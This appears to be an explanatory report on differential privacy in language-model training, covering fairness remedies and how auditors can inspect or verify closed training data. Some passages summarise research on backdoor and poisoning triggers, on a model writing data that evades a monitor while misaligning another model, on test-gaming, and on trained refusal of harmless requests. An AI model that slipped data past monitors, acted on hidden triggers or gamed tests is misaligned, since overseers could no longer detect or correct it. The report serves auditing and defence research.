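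This sampling method worked less well on iNaturalist, the collection of species photographs, where it narrowed the gap but sharply reduced overall accuracy. The smallest of the 13 groups had 309 of the 550,000 training images, so the formula raises their sampling rate about 137-fold, compared with 29-fold for blond men in CelebA. For a norm that appears in 50 of 100,000 records, treated as one of two groups, the increase would be 1,000-fold, so a developer would have to settle for a much smaller one.

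Kulynych and colleagues also compared their algorithm with DPSGD-F on the Adult census data, using four groups defined by sex and income.

| Training method | ε | Gap between best and worst group (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 66.0 | 83.6 |
| DP-SGD | 0.66 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| DPSGD-F | 0.70 | 65.7 | 83.2 |
| DP-IS-SGD | 0.71 | 24.6 | 76.6 |

DPSGD-F reduced the gap to its size under non-private training, with almost no loss of accuracy. DP-IS-SGD narrowed it much further but lowered accuracy by another 6.6 points.

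Neither method makes a rare example stand out much more clearly from the noise. In the census experiment, DP-IS-SGD sampled the smallest group about seven times as often, but Kulynych and colleagues had to raise the noise multiplier from 1 to 5 to keep ε about the same. In DPSGD-F, the noise grows with the highest clipping limit. Both methods help mainly because common examples counteract the rare ones less. This should help the model learn an exception that thousands of ordinary examples contradict, but it will do little for a behavior with so few examples that the noise hides it.

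### Do the group labels leak information?

Both algorithms need to know which group each example belongs to. These labels don't have to weaken the guarantee, since DP covers them like any other part of a record. But the guarantee doesn't cover exact group sizes if a developer uses them to set the sampling rates or publishes them, for example by announcing that the training data included 12 conversations about poisoning a spouse. Adding noise to the counts solves this. Creating a category because one user's conversation suggested it also leaks information, and adding noise to the counts won't hide that.

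Rare groups can also become more exposed in practice, even when the formal privacy guarantee holds. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) found that groups with more influence on the gradients also had a higher risk of privacy leaks. Preserving a rare norm may therefore cause users whose conversations teach it to lose some privacy.

Some methods don't use group labels during training. DPSGD-Global-Adapt shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of cutting only the long ones, so the batch keeps its overall direction. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested it on six datasets at ε = 5. When both methods were carefully tuned, it narrowed the accuracy gap between groups compared with DP-SGD on only two datasets, though it seldom made things worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive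 Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum value for a clipping limit that adjusts during training, so the limit can't fall low enough to erase small groups' gradients.

Developers could also tune standard DP-SGD better, and the X-ray results of Berrada and colleagues suggest that good training can be enough. But Demelius and colleagues found that tuning raised overall accuracy on all six of their datasets and narrowed the accuracy gap on only three.

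### Counterfactual examples

For language models, a developer can rewrite existing examples to show the rare pattern. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) did this for gender stereotypes in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*. They made a second version of the training text by swapping any word that appeared on a list of 248 gendered words, so "the man works as a doctor" became "the woman works as a doctor". They then fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, on both the original and the swapped text.

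Private fine-tuning without the twins increased gender bias on all six of their measures. Adding the twins reduced it on all six without making the private models noticeably worse at predicting text. In a smaller test at ε = 50, the gap in toxicity between prompts about men and women was 0.027 without DP, 0.098 with DP and 0.065 with both DP and twins, so the twins removed about half of the increase in the gap caused by DP.

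A twin repeats almost everything in the original sentence, so the two should count as one record, just as paraphrases should.

Swapping words is much harder for safety norms. Changing "the building is safe" to "the building is on fire" reverses the right advice about moving an injured person, so someone has to write a new answer. Once staff write both the situation and the answer, they may as well invent the whole example and leave it outside the privacy guarantee.

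### Larger batches, fewer parameters and outside rules

Larger batches improve private training overall but help less with behaviors learned from rare examples, because they use each record more often, which requires more noise at the same ε. They also require a lot of computation. According to the technical report *VaultGemma*, Google shortened its training sequences partly so that it could use larger batches, and each update combined 64 rounds of computation on 2,048 chips.

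Training fewer parameters reduces the total noise. With 14 million LoRA parameters instead of all 8 billion, the noise vector is about 24 times shorter. But LoRA doesn't protect existing refusals from bad data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72% to 79% of the time after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals too.

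A developer can also enforce some rules outside the model, using a separate classifier that reads each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. Private training of the main model doesn't change the classifier, and the developer can train the classifier without noise on exempt examples. However, the classifier can only catch harms that it recognizes, and anyone who downloads an open model can run the model without it. It also can't supply the right answer. If it blocks a bad reply about a spinal injury in a burning building, the user still doesn't get the advice to leave.

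Ordinary software can enforce some norms better than either kind of model. For example, if a support assistant may discuss an account only with authorized relatives, the account system can check authorization before it releases any data. The rule then holds even if the model never learned it.

### A test plan for developers

Any of these remedies could fail for a particular norm, or restore refusals while making over-refusal worse. Developers can check for both problems by comparing models trained with and without differential privacy in each category.

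1. Write the test before training. Cover each kind of harm, each language and each edge-case norm, with harmless look-alikes as separate categories. For each norm, include cases where the exception applies and cases where the usual rule does. About 200 prompts per category give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct between two models. Don't take prompts from the private data.
2. For each category, record how many training examples teach the behavior and how many people they came from. Keep the exact counts confidential.
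3. Test the starting model, so that later results show what changed.
4. Train at least five private models and five ordinary ones on the same data, with different random seeds. Tune the two kinds separately, because Demelius and colleagues found that settings chosen for ordinary training gave private models unpredictable accuracy. Every setting tried on the private data leaks a little more information, so do as much of the tuning as possible on similar public data.
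5. Add some ordinary models that stopped training early, when they were only as good at the new task as the private models, to check whether any protection comes from DP itself.
6. Sort answers into refusals, coherent answers and gibberish, and report all three for every category. Check separately whether the coherent answers are harmful. One measure can miss a problem that another finds: on the Adult data, Demelius and colleagues found that DP widened the gap between groups in accuracy but not in AUC.
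7. Compare the private and ordinary models in each category. With 30 categories and the usual 5% significance threshold, one or two will look worse by chance, so retest those with new prompts.
8. If both kinds of model lost a behavior, fine-tuning itself is probably the cause. If only the private models lost it, train them further on exempt examples and repeat the whole test, including the harmless prompts.

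## Do privacy protections keep auditors from the training data they need?

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from reading training data. An auditor, meaning an outside person or body that checks a model for safety or legal compliance, can read every record used to train the model if the developer and the law permit it. The usual obstacles are contracts, privacy law, trade secrecy and systems in which the data never leave users' devices. But differential privacy does reduce what auditors can infer about the data from the model alone, which makes permission to read the data more important.

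### Private models and closed data

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on patient notes at ε = 2. DP limits how much anyone can learn about one patient from the finished model. The notes are still on the hospital's servers, because DP-SGD uses each one to calculate its gradient, and an auditor with permission can open them. Another company might train without DP and refuse to show its data to anyone, in which case its model may leak private text that no outsider can check.

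| Barrier | What it restricts | Can an auditor read the data? |
|---|---|---|
| DP, with training on the developer's servers | What the trained model reveals about any one record | Yes |
| Federated learning | Movement of data off users' devices | No, and neither can the developer |
| Privacy law | Who may use personal data, and for what purpose | Sometimes, with a legal basis and safeguards |
| Contracts with customers | Any use that the contract doesn't allow | Only if the contract permits it |
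| Trade secrecy | Disclosure to competitors and the public | If the developer agrees or a law requires it |

People may confuse DP with closed data partly because developers often combine DP with federated learning, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with Reddit posts. In a real federated system, removing DP's clipping and noise would not let an auditor read the posts.

DP does affect what an auditor can publish. Testing the finished model causes no further privacy loss, however many questions the auditor asks. But if the auditor reads the patient notes and reports that three of them describe a certain rare disease, the report releases new information that the model's ε doesn't cover. The auditor can add noise to such counts or publish only broad conclusions.

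### What auditors can learn from the data

Most outside audits have relied on black-box access, which means querying the model and looking at its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this misses too much. No auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. Ordinary test sets rarely reveal backdoors and other unusual failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

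Access to the training data helps auditors design better tests and trace problems to their source. Casper and colleagues cite earlier inspections that found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, in widely used datasets whose users had overlooked it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, noting that a model's answers are direct evidence of how the system will behave in practice and that querying carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The two positions are compatible, and the dispute is about whether querying is enough. An auditor has to query the model in any case, because reading 50 examples of a refusal doesn't show that the model learned it, especially after private training.

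Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much each kind of access helps auditors detect harmful fine-tuning. The idea came from an Anthropic exercise in which a team searches for a hidden objective in a deliberately misaligned model. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight datasets designed to defeat safeguards and on five benign ones. Automatic content filters passed all eight harmful datasets. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then audited every model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. AUC here measures how reliably harmful models scored higher than benign ones, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

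| What the agent could do | AUC | Harmful models detected, 1% false alarms (%) | Harmful models detected, 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0.563 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Read the training data | 0.849 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Question the models and read the data | 0.788 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Question, read, and adapt the harmful requests to what it found | 0.865 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
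| Use all the tools | 0.811 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Questioning the models was barely better than guessing, while reading the training data was the most useful single tool. It helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. In one example, the standard requests drew harmful answers 4% of the time. When the agent put a trigger from the training data in front of each request, the rate rose to 57%.

The middle column is unreliable because five benign models audited 20 times each make only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. The 5% column is more reliable, and there the full set of tools has only a small advantage over reading and adapted requests. Repeating audits helped more than some of the extra tools did. When a second agent reviewed ten audits that used only questions and data, it detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

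Egler and colleagues were looking for harmful behavior that someone had put into a model. An auditor of a privately trained model may instead need to find a safety behavior that is missing, and nobody seems to have measured how well auditors can do this. Access to the training data should help here too. For example, an auditor who can only query a support assistant may not know about the company rule on when it may discuss an account with a customer's relative, but one who finds 20 examples of the rule in the training data can write a test for it.

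An auditor can also use the data to find out why the model failed. It may break the rule because nobody included any examples of it or because DP suppressed the effect of the 20 that were there. The model's answers look the same in both cases, but the developer has to write new examples to fix the first problem and change the training method to fix the second. A list of the intended norms, with a rough count of examples for each, would give the auditor much of this information without exposing any conversation.

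### What reading the data can miss

Training data can look harmless and still make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude for training data that a monitor like Anthropic's own would approve but that would still misalign a small research model. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play.

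The agent in the auditing study also often missed harmful text written in a cipher and number lists written by a misaligned model. It missed harmful examples that made up only 1% of a dataset until it got a tool that summarized every part of the data. Small samples can easily miss rare examples. If a dataset of 100,000 records contains 50 examples of a norm, an auditor who samples 100 records has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

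The effect of one part of the data can also depend on another part, which is a harder problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

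They found the same pattern in three other experiments. Training on outdated bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona. Another model was trained on answers that gamed a test, with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to do so, and it became misaligned under that prompt. In the third, an image classifier learned to label other digits as 7 if they had a white patch in the corner.

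| Behavior when the trigger is present | Trained on poisoned data without clean data (%) | Trained on a mixture with clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Reading other digits as a 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training could link German to either of them. Linking it to the number task takes the smaller change, and it has no effect on everyday questions. The clean lists contain the number task without any connection to German, so training has to link German to the name instead. The share of the behavior that appears is

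L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the rough match with the measured 0% and 72% isn't strong evidence for the explanation.

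This is a problem for any audit that covers only part of the data. A hospital might let an auditor read 3,000 safety examples written by its staff but keep the patient notes closed. Even if the auditor finds nothing wrong with the examples, they could have a different effect once the hospital mixes them with the notes. The risk is probably lower when the closed data look very different. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the matching clean data with math problems removed the effect, lowering the share of misaligned answers from 15.7% to 6.0%. Replacing it with general instructions lowered the share only to 9.7%.

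The language experiments used two small models and data the researchers constructed for the purpose, and none of the experiments used DP. The German behavior needed about 500 poisoned examples to appear, and private training would probably raise that minimum.

### How DP makes tracing harder

Auditors who can't read the data can try to infer what is in it. In a membership test, they use the model's output to judge whether a particular document was in the training data. DP limits such tests directly. If S is the set of models for which the test comes out positive, the definition of DP gives

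true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

This is the same limit that applies to learning a behavior from one example. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect a document that was in the data at most about 2.7% of the time. At larger privacy budgets the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful, but DP-SGD may hide more than the guarantee requires, as it did with the planted phone numbers.

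The privacy unit also affects what auditors can detect. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 of them. For the whole book, the guarantee weakens to about ε = 196, which is too weak to provide meaningful protection. An author might therefore be able to show that VaultGemma was trained on the book, but would have little chance of showing it for a single page.

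An auditor with access to the training data can search it for a particular document, so differential privacy mainly affects people without that access. For example, a patient may suspect that a hospital used their notes without permission. Differential privacy keeps the patient from proving this because it keeps all outsiders, including the patient, from learning whether the notes were used.

Tracing a behavior to the training examples behind it is difficult even for an auditor who has the data. The most direct method is to remove the suspected examples, train again and compare the two models. When ε is small, removing one record changes a rare behavior so little that ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide the effect.

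Groups of examples are easier to trace than single examples. At ε = 1, the group privacy formula implies that a group must contain at least about four records to raise a behavior's average rate from 1% to 50%. With DP-SGD, the real number is likely in the hundreds. An auditor can therefore largely rule out a single bad example as the cause and should look for a pattern that many records share. But each new training run uses the private data again, so publishing a comparison between runs uses more of the privacy budget.

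Comparing gradients takes less computation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. The method checks whether the gradients of training examples, here insecure code, point in similar directions to the gradients of the model's later harmful answers. An auditor with the data and the model can calculate these gradients whether or not the developer used DP.

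After private training, though, the gradients are a less reliable record of how each example affected the model. If an example's gradient had length 20 and the clipping limit was 1, an auditor who uses the full length will overestimate that example's effect 20-fold. Applying the same clipping limit in the analysis corrects this, but nothing corrects for the noise, which doesn't come from any example and can be far larger than the gradients of a whole batch, as it was in Jiang and colleagues' DP-SGD runs. If a model trained this way stops refusing a type of request, the cause may be the noise rather than any example.

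### What the law allows auditors to see

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimization. The regulation doesn't forbid audits. In practice, this principle favors giving an auditor 200 relevant conversations with the names removed over giving them the whole archive.

The EU's AI Act leaves the GDPR in force with two exceptions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. One exception concerns test programs under a regulator's supervision, and the other is a new Article 4a on bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the EU's official journal on July 24, added that article.

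Article 4a lets the provider of a high-risk AI system use sensitive personal data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the provider may use such data only to the extent "strictly necessary", and only if it can't detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic data. The law firm Cobalt notes that the permission isn't limited to providers of high-risk systems. The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January keeping the "strictly necessary" test, National Law Review reported.

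This rule is useful for studying disparate impact. A developer can't measure whether private training reduced accuracy more for a small ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group. It is less useful for finding lost refusals, because a model that gives everyone the same dangerous advice isn't biased. Article 4a also lets companies use data they hold but doesn't give outside auditors a right to see it. The 2024 version of the rule, Article 10(5), barred other parties from accessing sensitive data used under it.

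Regulators have stronger rights. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems full access to the training data when they need it for their work. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A general-purpose chatbot also usually isn't classed as high-risk.

The public gets only summaries of training data. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, signed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including whether these contain personal information. These documents don't include the records themselves, so an entry such as "customer conversations" doesn't show how many of the conversations concern self-harm.

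Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large AI developers starting in 2028. For now, outside auditors depend mostly on what developers agree to show them.

### Access by agreement

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see such material and publish their conclusions. Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include users' conversations, since a company may keep those from most of its employees.

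An auditor might get much less information, as happened in an earlier review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR using only that report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and which findings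 depended on them, which is a useful safeguard, particularly since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

These redactions protected trade secrets and were unrelated to DP. Other industries have workable ways to protect such secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices and sign confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors do. They also mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They think a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

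A secure room only partly solves the problem when the data are about other people. A confidentiality agreement between the hospital and an auditor makes a leak less likely, but the patients didn't sign it, and the auditor still reads their notes.

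## How can auditors check data they are not allowed to read?

Auditors can use noisy counts to check whether closed training data contain enough examples of a safety behavior. Finding a single harmful record is much harder, because DP is designed to hide single records. An auditor would have to search the raw data inside secure hardware, and the developer would have to agree to release the answer. Other techniques can show which data produced a model, or that a developer really used DP, but researchers have tried them only on small models.

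| Method | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | Roughly how many examples each category has | Whether any one record is there | Official statistics, such as the 2020 US census |
| Artificial samples | What common records look like | The real records, and most rare patterns | Simulations of data on users' phones |
| Secure hardware | Any result that both sides approve | Everything else | Pilots with a proprietary model and private test questions |
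| Proof of training data | Whether the declared data produced the model | Nothing, because the auditor must hold the data | Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Proof of private training | Whether the developer ran DP-SGD at the stated ε | The data and the model | Small image classifiers |
| Leakage tests | Whether a model leaks more than its developer promised | Most of the data | Language models with up to 13 billion parameters |

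### Noisy counts

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a chat model on its own conversations. An auditor wants to know how many of them show the assistant refusing to tell a relative about a patient's condition. The hospital counts them, adds random noise and reports the result. A common choice is Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, which is enough when one record can change the count by at most 1. The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is

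Pr(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

This chance is 5% when t is about 3/ε, so 95% of the time the answer is within 3 of the truth at ε = 1 and within 30 at ε = 0.1. If there are really 70 such conversations, the auditor will usually get a number between 67 and 73 at ε = 1, or between 40 and 100 at ε = 0.1. Even the wider range shows that the examples exist and that there are far fewer than the several hundred to few thousand that a model needed to learn an arbitrary trigger under DP in Amulet's experiment.

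The hospital can report counts for many categories without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as each conversation belongs to only one category. Adding or removing a conversation then changes only one count, so releasing all the counts together still satisfies ε = 1. With 30 categories, there is a 95% chance that every reported count is within about 6 of the true count.

Repeated questions about the same conversations do increase the total privacy loss. Ten rounds at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10, and keeping the total at 1 would raise the error in each round from 3 to 30. The counts also add to the privacy loss from training the model. If the hospital trained it at ε = 2 and then publishes counts at ε = 1, each record has a total guarantee of ε = 3. If the privacy unit is the patient, and one patient can have ten conversations, the noise has to be ten times larger.

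Noisy counts are nearly useless for finding one particular record. Suppose the auditor has heard that the data include a conversation in which the assistant explains how to poison someone. The true count is either 0 or 1, and the auditor's best strategy is to guess "yes" when the noisy count is above 0.5. This is right about 70% of the time at ε = 1 and 52% of the time at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Six such conversations would stand out fairly clearly at ε = 1, but it would take about 60 to stand out as clearly at ε = 0.1.

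A single bad record that auditors miss can hardly change the behavior of a privately trained model. Missing it still matters a great deal if the record is illegal to possess, such as an image of child abuse.

In practice, misclassified conversations may cause more error than the noise. For a large dataset, an automatic classifier will decide which conversations count as refusals. If it wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false hits in a dataset of 100,000, more than the 70 real examples. The auditor should test the classifier on public or invented conversations first.

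The hospital could also lie. Cryptography can prevent some lies. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) describes a method by Bell and colleagues that lets a server prove it computed a noisy count correctly. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes VerDP, an earlier system that proves, without revealing the data, that private queries were answered correctly. A correct count can still mislead if it comes from the wrong dataset, so the auditor also needs evidence that the hospital trained its model on the data it counted.

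### Artificial samples of closed data

Counting works only if the auditor knows what to count. People who inspect data often notice problems they weren't looking for, and reading artificial samples can sometimes reveal such problems too. The developer trains a second model with DP to imitate the closed data, and the auditor reads what that model writes. The auditor can generate as many samples as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, because of the post-processing rule.

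Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues used this method to find bugs in data that stay on users' phones (*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, 2019). They simulated a keyboard app with posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They introduced a bug that joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the app treated "i have", for example, as one unknown word. They then trained a private model to imitate the unknown words.

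The model's most probable words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the bug, but "i have" and "i am" came first and second with it. A developer who saw that list would know what had gone wrong without reading anyone's posts. The privacy guarantee was fairly loose, with a budget of ε = 9.22 for each user's whole contribution.

In a second test, a faulty update inverted the colors of handwritten characters on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users whose handwriting the app recognized well and another on users whose handwriting it recognized badly. Comparing the two sets of images made the bug obvious. This simulation had only 3,400 users and gave no meaningful privacy (ε was about 10 million). The researchers calculated that an app with 2 million users could get the same image quality at ε between 1.5 and 2.4.

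Both bugs were common. Augenstein and colleagues describe bugs that affect only a small amount of data as an unsolved problem, and these are the bugs that matter to safety auditors. Rare records can be missing from artificial samples for several reasons. A random sample can easily miss a norm that appears in only 50 of 100,000 conversations, even when it is drawn from the real data. Private training also suppresses what the generator learns from those 50 conversations, just as it does in the main model. Image generators of the type used in the second test can also end up producing only a few kinds of picture.

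If the developer trained a generator on only the 50 relevant conversations, much as Augenstein and colleagues trained one on each group of users, the noise would overwhelm such a small dataset. So if a norm is missing from an artificial sample, the auditor can't conclude that it is missing from the data.

A strange record in the sample is not good evidence either. The private models that Ramesh and colleagues tested invented fluent details about topics they had failed to learn, and a generator could invent a shocking conversation in the same way. The auditor should treat such a record as a lead and follow it up with a count.

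### Running the auditor's code in secure hardware

An auditor who needs exact answers can send a program to the data. The program reads every record, but the auditor receives only the results that the data's owner has agreed to release. Each side has to trust that the other can't cheat, and a secure enclave can provide much of that trust.

An enclave is a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts its memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running inside. Before uploading anything, each party compares this fingerprint with the one it expects, to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't collude with the cloud provider.

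On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a proprietary model of its class, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. The tests hid the questions from Google and the model's parameters from the evaluators.

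*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parties approved each other's code. Each uploaded its program to the enclave with any secret parts blacked out. Software then checked that the hidden parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. The enclave ran the programs only after both sides agreed.

The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary functions that nobody could check against the list, and AVERI accepted this. The evaluators couldn't independently rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and they relied on Google's own service to verify the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues report these gaps and plan to work on them. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

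The pilot protected a model and test questions, not training data, but the same arrangement could work for training data, with the hospital's conversations replacing the model and the auditor's search program replacing the questions. The closest precedent is a 2023 social media pilot described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). Outside researchers studied which videos Dailymotion, a French video platform, had shown people, without seeing the data themselves. The Dailymotion pilot used software from OpenMined, the nonprofit whose tools also ran the Gemini tests.

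Secure hardware hides the data during the computation, but it doesn't limit what the result reveals. Adding noise to the result would limit that, but it would again make single records hard to check.

In some cases, an exact answer is worth the loss of privacy. For example, a hospital might allow a search for known illegal images that reports only "yes" or "no". A "yes" would reveal that the data contains at least one such image, which noisy counts can't establish. The hospital and the auditor should agree on these exceptions in advance.

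The technology is moving toward regular use. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations meant to help NIST develop voluntary standards. But auditors can only check a developer's data this way if the developer offers it. In May 2026, the British government's AI institute received no information about how companies train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

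### Proving which data trained a model

A developer could give an auditor a clean dataset and train the model on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this. The developer computes a hash of each training record, which is a short string that changes completely if even one character of the record changes. Together, the hashes determine the random seed for training, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

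The auditor later receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and makes three checks:

1. Recompute the seed from the data, and confirm that it gives the reported starting parameters and order.
2. Test whether each checkpoint has memorized the records that came just before it. A language model predicts text better right after training on it, and this advantage then fades.
3. Repeat short stretches of training that look suspicious, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

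The second check measures how much lower the model's error is on a training record than on text it has never seen. In tests on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters, checking 1% of the records was enough to detect when a developer had skipped part of the declared data or invented checkpoints. The first two checks together add about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

Data added secretly are harder to detect, because auditors can't test for records they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues added code amounting to 5% of the data in one part of training, the memorization check did not detect it. But the model's parameters had moved unusually far during that part of the training, and repeating it exposed the difference.

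The method can't yet detect a small number of added records or a planted backdoor. Choi and colleagues write that an efficient check is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few records. A developer who listed 50 examples of a rare norm but left them out of training would therefore probably not be caught.

DP creates further problems for the second and third checks. The second relies on memorization, which DP suppresses. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives private training, and the results with planted phone numbers suggest it would be much weaker. The third requires the auditor to reproduce the noise the developer added. Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so a leak of the random seed would undo the privacy guarantee.

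*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks each training step as it happens. The developer declares a batch of data and reports the updated model. The auditor repeats the step on the same batch but updates only the last layer or layers, which makes the check about three times faster than the training step. If the two results differ by more than honest runs normally do, the auditor rejects the step.

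They tested this on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and report that it reliably detects batches in which at least 10% of the examples carry a backdoor. Rare safety examples usually make up a far smaller share. The experiments also suggest that refusing is easier to teach than complying. With 10% altered examples, Llama-3.2-1B learned to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger 56% of the time on average, though results varied widely. When the altered examples instead taught it to comply with harmful requests, it complied only 18% of the time, up from 6% before.

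Both methods require the auditor to hold the training data, so neither helps when the auditor isn't allowed to read it. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on an isolated computer that both sides trust, which would let the developer hand over only the hashes.

### Proving that training was private

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, prove something narrower without revealing the data or the model. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret. It works in three stages:

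1. The developer commits to the training data. This is like putting them in a sealed envelope: the auditor can't look inside, and the developer can't change the contents.
2. The two sides create a random seed together. The developer commits to a secret random number, the auditor sends another, and the seed combines both. The developer can't pick a seed that gives conveniently small noise, and the auditor never learns the seed.
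3. The developer trains the model and proves that every step followed DP-SGD, including the sampling, the clipping, the noise and the update.

The auditor can then calculate ε from the agreed settings. In the largest test, a model reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with a proven ε of 0.55, after about 100 hours. But the model was a very simple classifier on top of an image network already trained on public pictures. Proving the gradient for one example with 8,192 input numbers took about 3 seconds. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that proving the full training of a complex model would take too much computation in most cases, so a proof for a large language model is a long way off.

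The proof also covers only what happened after the developer committed to the dataset. If the developer had first copied one patient's details into ten records, the proof would still be valid, but the patient would have a much weaker guarantee than the stated ε suggests. Nor does the proof measure safety, so a dataset with no refusals can receive the same certificate as one with thousands.

An auditor could learn more by requiring the developer to prove the counts on the same committed data used in the proof of training. Together, the two proofs would show that the 70 refusals were in the data that produced the model. This is possible in principle, since both kinds of proof start from committed data, but the computation required would limit it to small models for now.

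### Planted records and leakage tests

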